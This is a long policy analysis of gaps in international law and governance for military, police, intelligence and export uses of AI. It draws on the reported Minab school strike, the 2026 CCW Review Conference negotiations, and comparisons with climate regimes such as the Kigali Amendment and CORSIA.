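The best-documented recent case involves the Maven Smart System, software from the US company Palantir that grew out of a Pentagon project to analyse drone video. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran.

Experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found that two US cruise missiles had hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They also concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound, as Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports. An Associated Press investigation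 also found that at least one US missile had struck the school. The death toll is uncertain. Iranian state media gave 168, and the International Commission of Jurists (2026), a non-governmental organisation, told the Human Rights Council that at least 175 people had died. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

Maven's part in the strike is much less certain. Most public information about it comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which EconoTimes summarises and which relied on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still listed the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack. They also said that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked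 the lack of an assessment partly to staff cuts. It did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

Others dispute parts of this account or cannot confirm it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said that, in his own assessment, a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon's findings could settle much of this. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

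Humanitarian law covered the attack, whatever part Maven played in it, so the gap here is in enforcement. The law prohibits attacks on schools that are not military objectives and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. The UN experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and they did not need a rule on AI to do so. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and the department pointed out that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council.

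There may also be a gap in the rules earlier in the process. No international rule sets how recent the records behind an AI recommendation must be, how long a person must examine the recommendation, or what an army must log so that investigators can reconstruct the decision. It is unclear whether such rules would have saved the school. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Washington blamed outdated maps, so old records can cause disasters without AI. But Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, which leaves less time to notice that a record is old.

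### Police and private security

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) does not cover a police force that uses an armed drone against a suspect. The EU AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition to identify people in public places, but it has no rules on the use of force.

Human rights law limits when police may kill. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 parties, prohibits arbitrary killing. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. Under the UN's non-binding Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990), police may intentionally use lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. A drone that attacks when it matches a face cannot detect whether the person has surrendered or poses any threat at that moment, so it would almost certainly fail this test.

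The rules are less clear for AI that uses less-lethal force. Police might want a drone that releases tear gas when a crowd crosses a line, or a robot that stuns a person who refuses to drop a knife. Treaties have made exceptions for police before, as the ban on chemical weapons does for tear gas. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, advised states not to put autonomous weapons into operation, in war or peace, unless it is established that their use respects the right to life. However, each state decides for itself whether it has met this condition.

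So far the most specific limits on police use of robots have come from local politics. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a remote-controlled robot. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision about a week later after protests. An officer controlled the robot in Dallas and would have done so in San Francisco. No international forum took up either case, and none has a rule on which police functions a machine may perform alone.

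Private security is covered even less. Suppose a mining company buys the drone to keep intruders off a remote site. Human rights treaties bind the state, which must take reasonable steps to protect people from private violence, and national criminal law will normally apply to a killing. The main international text on private military and security companies, the Montreux Document of 2008, is not binding and deals with armed conflict. Where the local police are weak, or depend on the mining company for vehicles and fuel, there may in practice be no outside limit on what the drone does.

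### Surveillance by intelligence agencies

An intelligence service could take the face-matching software used in an armed drone and run it on footage it already holds. Agencies have long collected more recordings and messages than their staff could review, and this has accidentally protected people's privacy. Software that transcribes, translates and matches faces removes much of that protection. A law that limits only what an agency may collect does not restrict how it searches the material it already has.

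Intelligence agencies' use of AI is the closest of the five settings to a strict mandate gap, because no forum that can bind states has authority over it. The EU AI Act and the Framework Convention both have exemptions for national security, and the UN bodies that may discuss intelligence work can only make recommendations.

Some law still applies to this use at home. The Covenant protects privacy, and in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) the European Court of Human Rights required safeguards at every stage of bulk interception, including when analysts select what to examine. National judges and parliaments can apply those standards to AI, but the protection is weaker for people in other countries.

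### Exports of surveillance tools

Export controls can treat a drone and its facial recognition software differently. The Wassenaar lists cover some larger drones and, since 2013, tools for breaking into devices and monitoring internet traffic. They have no entry for ordinary facial recognition software, so it may be exported from many countries without a licence. Some national and EU laws have catch-all clauses that control unlisted items based on their intended use, but sellers in countries without such a clause don't have to check how the software will be used.

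Membership is the other difficulty. China exports both drones and surveillance systems but is outside Wassenaar. Israel is also outside but applies the Wassenaar lists through its own law. China has joined the Arms Trade Treaty, but Russia never did, and the United States signed it but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. The treaty covers weapons such as combat aircraft, missiles and small arms, so it might apply to the armed drone but would not apply to the software alone.

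The EU AI Act does not stop a European firm from exporting a system that it could not lawfully sell at home, as long as the system and its output are used outside the Union. If a foreign customer uploads footage to the seller's server and receives the names of people in it, national authorities can reasonably disagree about whether an export has taken place.

### Commercial models in armed forces

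A drone maker knows that it is selling a drone, but a general-purpose model can write, translate, program or analyse images for any customer. Its developer may build it for offices and later find that an army is using it. The civilian forums cover the model while the company develops it, and the military forums cover what the army does with it. No forum covers the transfer from civilian to military use, and no rule requires anyone to test again whether a model trained to summarise business documents can safely summarise intelligence reports.

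The supplier's contract may then contain the only specific limit, and two episodes suggest that such limits are weak. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Llama, a downloadable model from the US company Meta, for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but once someone has downloaded a model the company has no practical way to take it back. A few days later Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors, which shows how easily a supplier can waive its own terms.

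In the second episode, in early 2026, the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to accept any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance within the United States and on fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and other suppliers could take its place.

Even if Anthropic had won outright, its two restrictions would not have closed the main gaps described here. They do not prevent an army from using a model to recommend targets to an officer, or protect foreigners abroad from surveillance. Compliance is also hard to monitor. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time of the Minab strike, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, did not know what part, if any, the model had played in it. A supplier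 that cannot see how a customer uses its product can hardly enforce a contract, and the people harmed are not parties to that contract.

### Does general international law already fill these gaps?

Several governments would reject much of this analysis. They hold that general international law applies to everything states do, with or without AI, so a use can be regulated even if no rule addresses it specifically. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law was "fully applicable" to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also opposes new binding rules because it considers existing law sufficient, ThePrint reported in March 2026.

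Existing international law can apply to AI even where no AI-specific rule exists. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including future ones. The CCW group's draft likewise states that humanitarian law is "applicable regardless of the technology used". The law of state responsibility, as the International Law Commission set it out in 2001, makes a state answerable for what its army, police and intelligence services do, even when they exceed their instructions, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by blaming software. Existing rules can also be reinterpreted. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) lists this as one of three ways in which international regulation of AI can develop, along with adding to old treaties and writing new ones.

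Specific rules can also do harm in two ways that a general duty not to attack civilians does not. Governments may read a list of prohibited uses as permission for everything that is not on it, and a definition written around today's systems can become outdated before enough states ratify the treaty.

Existing law covers several of these cases. A strike on a school is unlawful whether the target came from an analyst, a map or Maven. Using a police drone to kill a suspect who poses no threat violates the right to life, even if the drone is flown by a contractor to whom the state has given police powers. An autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal to use. New rules might make these violations easier to prevent or prove, but the gap is mostly in enforcement.

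The reply is weaker where the general rule leaves a judgement to whoever applies it. Humanitarian law requires "feasible" precautions, and two armies bound by it can honestly disagree about whether ten seconds of human review is enough when a system produces hundreds of targets a day. Austria's delegate told the same preparatory meeting that states needed legal clarity to avoid a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

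States disagree about whether human rights law applies to surveillance across borders. The Covenant requires each party to respect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States holds that a person must meet both conditions, so a foreigner abroad has no claim. The Human Rights Committee holds that either is enough. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that British interception carried out in Britain could violate the privacy of people living elsewhere. The ruling helps people abroad challenge Council of Europe members that process data at home, but it does not bind the United States or China, and it is uncertain whether it applies to data that an agency both collects and analyses abroad. Outside human rights law, international law has no clear general prohibition of spying.

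Private actors are a second exception, because general international law mostly addresses states. The mining company's conduct is attributed to the state only if the company exercises governmental authority or acts under the state's direction or control. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call on companies to respect human rights but are not legally binding. The same applies to a firm that exports surveillance tools or supplies a model to an army. Its home state may be responsible if it knowingly assists a violation, but a government that asks no questions about a sale may be able to claim that it did not know.

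The third exception concerns duties before deployment. General law mainly applies to what a state has already done, while the missing rules would require testing, documentation and limits in advance. Humanitarian law does impose one important advance duty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Turkey are not parties, though some of them review weapons as a matter of policy. States rarely publish their reviews, and it is debatable whether software that only advises a commander is a "means or method of warfare". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines that question for AI in military decision-making.

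The CCW talks have not yet extended the duty to review weapons. The December 2025 draft says states "should" review autonomous weapons. By September 2026, according to the United Nations' transcript, Turkey's delegate was listing the paragraph on reviews among those that use "must". The delegate said Turkey understood the word to restate each state's existing obligations, including those of states outside Additional Protocol I. On that reading, the talks would not create a review duty for any state that lacked one.

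## Why do the gaps arise, and who keeps them open?

Some of these gaps exist because nobody foresaw the technology, and others because governments asked for them. Both kinds can look the same in a treaty text, but drafting records help to tell them apart. So does the reaction when somebody points out a gap, since people tend to propose fixes for an oversight, while governments tend to object to closing a gap that suits them. The difference can fade over time, because a government that gained a freedom by accident may later defend it.

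### Causes that nobody planned

Most of the relevant mandates are older than the technology. In 1950, while the UN Commission on Human Rights was drafting the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the United States proposed the words "within its territory", mainly to avoid owing the treaty's duties to people in countries it then occupied, such as Germany and Japan. The United States now uses those words to argue that the Covenant does not protect foreigners abroad from surveillance.

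Governments also send different people to each forum. Disarmament diplomats attend the CCW, trade negotiators go to the WTO, and engineers from national institutes write ISO standards. They have little reason to raise uses of AI outside their own fields, and doing so may annoy colleagues in other ministries. The arrangement can also sustain itself. Political scientists C. Randall Henning and Tyler Pratt point out that the division of work among international bodies affects how much influence each ministry has at home, which in turn shapes what its government wants abroad.

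Many definitions describe an object when the harm comes from how it is used. The CCW restricts weapons, export lists control items, and the WTO's rules apply to products and services. The same face-matching software can sort holiday photographs or pick a person out of a crowd for arrest, so a rule about the software has to cover both uses or miss both. Drafters have a good reason to prefer objects, though, because a customs officer can check a drone's range against a list but cannot check what the buyer will do with it. The CCW's experts similarly defined autonomous weapons by what a system can do, and their definition leaves out software that only recommends targets, however heavily an army relies on it.

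### Gaps that governments ask for

The exclusion of military AI from the General Assembly's civilian bodies was deliberate, since negotiators extended it over successive drafts in 2025. The defence and security exclusions in the Framework Convention and the EU AI Act were also deliberate, although the EU's founding treaties gave its legislators little choice over national security.

One argument for such exclusions is that a narrow treaty may protect more people than a wide one that fewer states join. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel all signed the Framework Convention, and they would probably have refused a treaty that bound their intelligence services. The argument would be much stronger if another forum covered what the treaty leaves out, but no forum with binding powers has done so for intelligence work.

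A consensus rule lets a single state keep a gap open, because the forum can act only if no member objects. Under majority voting, a state needs allies to block a proposal, and governments choose their forums partly for this reason. In November 2026, Russia won a majority vote for its draft on civilian AI in a General Assembly committee, over American and European objections. That same month, it used the consensus rule at the CCW in Geneva to stop a majority that wanted to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. This pattern fits forum shopping, which means choosing the existing forum most likely to give the result one wants. It does not prove Russia's motive, since the CCW was already handling autonomous weapons.

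Some scholars think that states also create or keep overlapping bodies on purpose. Pratt has argued that they do so to gain leverage in negotiations. Henning found that during the euro debt crisis, states arranged the relations among the three lenders (the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund) to keep as much control over them as possible.

There is less evidence that anyone has done this with AI. Governments that fear a strong AI body have reason to like the tight limits on the General Assembly's new Panel and Dialogue, but those limits may just be what 193 states could agree on.

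Supporters of new rules can also leave a gap open by deferring to a forum already working on the issue. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, complained that the Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" but did not order new consultations. The coalition read the resolution as an attempt to support the CCW's expert group without prejudging its outcome. Deferring was reasonable while the group was making progress, but it left the subject with a body in which any one state could block action.

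### Hierarchy and differentiation

Henning and Pratt propose a general theory of how the structure of a regime complex affects what states do. They use two measures, hierarchy and differentiation, to predict how far states will adjust their policies to the rules and what dissatisfied states will do. Hierarchy is the extent to which some institutions accept another's right to make the definitive rules. Differentiation is the extent to which institutions do different jobs, or do the same job in different regions. Dissatisfied states may move an issue to another existing institution (regime shifting) or set up a rival one (competitive regime creation).

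| | Institutions do different jobs | Institutions do similar jobs |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear hierarchy** | Consistent rules and strong compliance; dissatisfied states fight inside existing bodies. Example: financial regulation, with more than 20 standard-setting bodies under the Financial Stability Board | Some conflict between rules, which the top body contains; middling compliance; regime shifting more common than new bodies. Example: peacekeeping under the UN |
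| **No hierarchy** | Little forum shopping, because no other body does the same job; middling compliance; dissatisfied states create new bodies. Example: climate change | Most forum shopping and weakest compliance; both regime shifting and new bodies. Example: biodiversity |

Five companion articles tested these predictions on eight regime complexes, and their findings mostly matched the theory. Lending in the euro crisis was an exception. The lenders' roles overlapped and none had authority over the others, yet governments adjusted their policies more than predicted, which Henning attributes to collaboration that the states arranged. These results give the theory some support, but the same project produced the theory and chose the cases.

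On this theory, specialised bodies clash less and states find it harder to shop among them, but the bodies do not necessarily cover more. Henning and Pratt compare the jobs of existing bodies, so a complex can score high on differentiation even if those jobs leave half the field untouched. Avoiding conflict may even widen a gap, because an organisation that stays away from a rival's subject will also tend to stay away from the uncertain areas between them. In a hierarchy, the top body could at least ask one of the others to take on the neglected use. Gaps should therefore be most likely to go unattended when bodies are specialised and have no higher body above them. The companion articles did not test this inference from the theory.

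AI governance fits more than one cell of the table. The OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the General Assembly have all adopted broad principles or codes for AI, which overlap considerably and have no agreed ranking. More specific work is divided among the CCW, which covers autonomous weapons, the Council of Europe, which covers human rights, and the EU, which regulates its own market. AI can therefore have both too many declarations and too few rules. The REAIM summits fit the prediction for specialised bodies without a hierarchy, because they were a new forum for military uses of AI that the CCW did not discuss.

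### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide whether to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. It started from a set of elements for a possible instrument, which the expert group had adopted by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair in the United Nations transcript. Even that text had been hard to agree on. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, reports that Belgium had warned beforehand against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs.

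The number of states behind a joint call for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring group linked to the campaign for a treaty. On 22 October 2026, 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, asked the conference for a strict negotiating mandate. Led by Ireland, they proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

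By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots' count had reached 98, which the campaign reported under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 states slightly more cautiously, as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. If all of them are parties to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its 128 members.

The conference lost time at the start to a dispute over observers' rights. The CCW has long let observers such as the EU speak at its meetings, but the day before the opening, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object. Russia then blocked the agenda on the Monday, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the dispute disrupted the conference.

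The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He writes for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and bases part of his account on what delegates said in the corridors. News reports give the same outcome.

Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which in UN drafts mark wording that states have not agreed on. Delegates had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". They had also argued over the purpose of a new text, which the draft now suggested would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

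A version on Friday afternoon proposed a "framework protocol". According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework treaty with five protocols. During the night, the treaty's supporters made repeated concessions, and the text changed to a plain "protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements without that presumption.

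At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the text contained neither. The second objection is odd because the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons".

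Under the final mandate, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The Guardian said that the instrument "may not carry any legal obligations", according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. There was some progress, since the group may now draft the instrument itself, whereas its previous mandate allowed it to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, 2025). But any party can still block the text in the group or later block a decision to make it binding.

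### The reasons for the objections

The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist. The Guardian reported that it would largely leave each state to set its own controls in line with humanitarian law. Russia repeated that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and cited a paper it had submitted in 2024, which held that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In the final hours, the head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Some delegates took this for a bargaining tactic, since a negotiator without authority to compromise can demand more from the other side.

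The claim that existing law is enough does not fully explain the objections. A state that already obeys existing law would give up very little by accepting a text that only restated it, and by Thursday the draft had moved most of the way towards one. A government could reply that restating a rule changes it, because a protocol that listed the "feasible" precautions for autonomous weapons would reduce a commander's discretion. This is a serious argument, but a government that makes it accepts that existing law leaves something open.

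It is harder to say how much each country contributed to the result. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia as the state that blocked negotiations, while Jurist and Løvold name both Russia and the United States. Løvold reports that the last objections came from Russia. Under consensus, a state that shares an objection does not need to voice it, so nobody outside the American delegation can be sure whether the United States would have blocked the two o'clock text alone.

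### Why this is a rule gap

Autonomous weapons fall within the CCW's mandate. The parties can add a protocol on any conventional weapon, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995, and they have had an expert group on autonomous weapons since 2016. Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Dutch representative in Geneva, quotes the group's 2023 mandate to take into account "the example of existing Protocols within the Convention". None of the reported objections in November was that the subject belonged in another forum. States disagreed about the verb and the legal form, so the CCW lacks a rule on these weapons.

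The CCW's parties last agreed restrictions on a particular weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on landmines. The Guardian reported that the CCW had passed no new laws regulating weapons for 30 years, although the parties did adopt a protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions in 2003. States that lost patience with the CCW made separate treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty on autonomous weapons made that way would escape the veto, but Russia and the United States could stay out, and the rule gap would become a membership gap. The same could happen inside the CCW, since a protocol binds only the parties that accept it.

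A protocol based on the current draft would leave a good deal uncovered even if every party accepted it. Campaigners object that the September text does not address weapons designed to strike people, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*. The draft discussed in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" (Al-Monitor, 2026). An army could take this to require close supervision in a city but very little at sea, and two armies could interpret it differently for the same city. The protocol would also not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, or police use of autonomous weapons.

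## How did climate governance deal with emissions that no forum controlled?

Climate diplomacy has had gaps like the CCW's for decades, long enough to see how some of them ended. Governments adopted its main treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), in 1992, and added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. In practice, they left some sources of warming to other bodies, including the fuel that ships and aircraft burn between countries and a family of refrigerants that spread because of the treaty on the ozone layer. It was also unclear which body should govern a proposed remedy for warming, fertilising the ocean so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide.

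In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2011) gave the best-known defence of this scattered arrangement, which they called a regime complex. They argued that such a loose arrangement could adapt better than any single comprehensive treaty that governments would realistically accept. They attached conditions to this claim, and doubted that even the complex then emerging would cut emissions fast enough to stop warming at two degrees. The three cases below test their argument, because in each a narrower body than the UNFCCC took up the problem.

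### Refrigerants between the ozone and climate treaties

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners needed replacements, and many switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), some after using hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) in the interim. HFCs do not deplete ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. The most potent one warms the climate 14,800 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide, according to the UNEP OzonAction fact sheet *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*.

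Under the ozone treaty, HFCs were part of the solution. The Kyoto Protocol set each developed country one combined limit for six greenhouse gases, including HFCs, so a government could meet its target by cutting carbon dioxide while HFC use grew. Developing countries had no limits, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Kyoto's offset scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, made matters worse by giving some factories a reason to make more of the refrigerant HCFC-22 and of HFC-23, a waste gas from its production. These factories earned more from credits for destroying the waste gas than from selling the refrigerant.

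In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs into the ozone treaty, and the United States, Canada and Mexico made a similar proposal the next year. The parties then spent several years arguing over whether to form a group to discuss the idea, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016). India, China and Brazil objected that gases harmless to ozone belonged under the UNFCCC. This was a reasonable reading of the ozone treaty, but it also served their interests, since the climate treaties put most of the duties on developed countries.

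The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) sets out the case for controlling HFCs through the ozone forum. The legal basis was the Vienna Convention, the Montreal Protocol's parent treaty, which obliges parties to protect health and the environment, including from climate changes that affect the ozone layer. The practical reasons seem stronger. HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year, mainly because the Protocol was phasing out the older chemicals, and substitutes for HFCs existed for many uses. The Protocol also limits each country's production and consumption (production plus imports minus exports), which are much easier to measure than leaks from millions of air conditioners.

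In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to use the ozone treaty to reduce HFCs, while still accounting for emissions under the climate treaties. The ozone treaty's parties agreed in Dubai in November 2015 to negotiate an amendment, and adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, early on 15 October 2016. Some papers, including *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), date the amendment to 2015, possibly because of the Dubai decision.

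The UNFCCC's main duties apply to greenhouse gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol", so adding HFCs to the ozone treaty might have created a new gap by removing them from the climate treaty. Article III of the amendment, reproduced in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), prevented this by stating that the amendment is not intended to have that effect. Unlike the savings clauses that Raustiala and Victor described, which keep two treaties apart, this one keeps both in force over the same gases.

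### How the Kigali Amendment works

The amendment sets four schedules, each a series of cuts from a baseline. A country's baseline combines its average HFC use in certain years with a share of its earlier HCFC baseline, to allow for equipment still changing from HCFCs to HFCs. Quantities are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a tonne of a stronger greenhouse gas counts for more.

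| Countries | Baseline | Start | Later cuts | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | HFC average for 2011–13, plus 15% of HCFC baseline | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | HFC average for 2011–13, plus 25% | 5% cut in 2020 | 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | HFC average for 2020–22, plus 65% | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
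| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | HFC average for 2024–26, plus 65% | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

For example, a developed country that used 100 million tonnes of HFCs a year in 2011–13 and had an HCFC baseline of 40 million would start from 106 million tonnes. From 2036 it could use no more than about 16 million.

The late dates for developing countries were a concession needed to reach agreement. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that India's proposed schedule for developing countries would avoid about 26 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050 and cost the treaty's fund between US$9.3 billion and US$14.2 billion. The North American proposal would have avoided about 76 billion tonnes for US$3.4 billion to US$5.3 billion. A slower schedule costs more, presumably because countries build more HFC factories that they later have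 to convert. The final deal fell between the two proposals.

Since 1990, developed countries have used the Multilateral Fund to pay the agreed extra costs that developing countries face under the treaty. By October 2026 the fund had approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries, worth US$174.5 million. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the parties agreed a budget of US$695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which US$335 million was carried over.

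The Kigali Amendment also requires parties to license imports and exports of HFCs. From 2033 they must ban HFC trade with states that have not joined. A country outside the amendment would then struggle to buy HFCs even to service its existing air conditioners. The ban needed 70 ratifications to take effect, and 175 of the ozone treaty's 198 parties have ratified, so the remaining 23 have a strong reason to join before 2033.

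### What the amendment has achieved so far

The amendment was adopted seven years after the first proposal and entered into force on 1 January 2019. The Secretariat expects it to prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050, and to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. These figures assume that annual HFC emissions would otherwise almost triple, from 1.45 billion tonnes in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050, and that governments keep to schedules that run until 2047.

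World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. All but one of the developed parties have met their first targets, according to an earlier draft of the Ozone Secretariat's briefing. China introduced quotas in 2024 and has since kept its production a total of 1.185 billion tonnes below its treaty limit, according to the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily (2026).

The amendment probably wasn't responsible for all of this progress. The EU began cutting HFC supplies under its own law in 2015. In developing countries, production and consumption peaked in 2022, the last year that counted towards most of those countries' baselines. Some producers may have raised output during the baseline years to get a higher limit, in which case part of the later fall was a return to normal. China's wide margin could also reflect either a rapid change or a generous limit.

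Enforcement is also a problem. Scientists measure more HFC-23 in the atmosphere than countries' reported emissions can explain. In November 2026 the parties encouraged members to share data voluntarily and asked for further analysis, but they could not agree on stronger licensing systems or measures against illegal trade.

### Aviation: the CORSIA scheme

It is not obvious which country should be responsible for the emissions from a flight from London to Lagos. Governments report emissions from fuel sold for international journeys separately from their national totals, so no national target covers them. The Kyoto Protocol deferred to other forums on these emissions. Article 2.2 told developed countries to pursue reductions through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), but it set no target or deadline.

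The forums' principles also conflicted. Kyoto placed duties only on developed countries, whereas ICAO and the IMO generally apply the same rules to every aircraft or ship, whatever its flag. Uniform rules make practical sense because a Greek owner could avoid rules limited to developed countries by registering a ship in Panama or Liberia. But many developing countries saw uniform rules as a way to impose duties that Kyoto had spared them.

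In 2012 the EU stopped waiting for a global scheme and put all flights to and from its airports into its emissions trading system. China, India, Russia and the United States objected, and a US law allowed the government to bar American airlines from taking part. The EU soon suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. The assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) agreed in 2013 to develop a global scheme, and in October 2016 it adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA).

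CORSIA requires airlines to buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, but does not cap the airlines' own emissions. The credits must cover the sector's emissions above a baseline, which since 2024 has been 85% of the 2019 level. If emissions on the covered routes return to their 2019 level, 15% of them are above the baseline, so an airline that emits 10 million tonnes on those routes must buy credits for 1.5 million. Until 2032 the calculation uses only the growth of the whole sector, so an airline that has not grown must offset the same share of its emissions as one that has doubled in size.

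The scheme covers only routes between participating states. Participation is voluntary until the end of 2026, and China, India and Russia stayed out of this stage. From 2027 it becomes compulsory for most states with large aviation sectors, although each government enforces the rules on its own airlines. Airlines owed nothing for 2021 to 2023, because traffic had not recovered from the pandemic, and they have until January 2028 to hand in credits for 2024 to 2026. The scheme's effect on emissions will depend largely on the quality of those credits. In a 2010 draft of their article, Keohane and Victor cited studies suggesting that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits from Kyoto's offset scheme did not represent real reductions.

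### Shipping: a framework that governments postponed twice

Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The IMO adopted energy efficiency rules for new ships in 2011, but total emissions can still rise if trade grows, and the IMO estimates that they rose almost 10% between 2012 and 2018. In 2023 its members set a goal of net-zero emissions by or around 2050, and in April 2025 they approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16.

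The framework would have made large ships gradually reduce the emissions per unit of energy in their fuel. It set a looser and a stricter target for each year. A ship would have paid US$100 for each tonne of emissions between the two targets and US$380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would have gone into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

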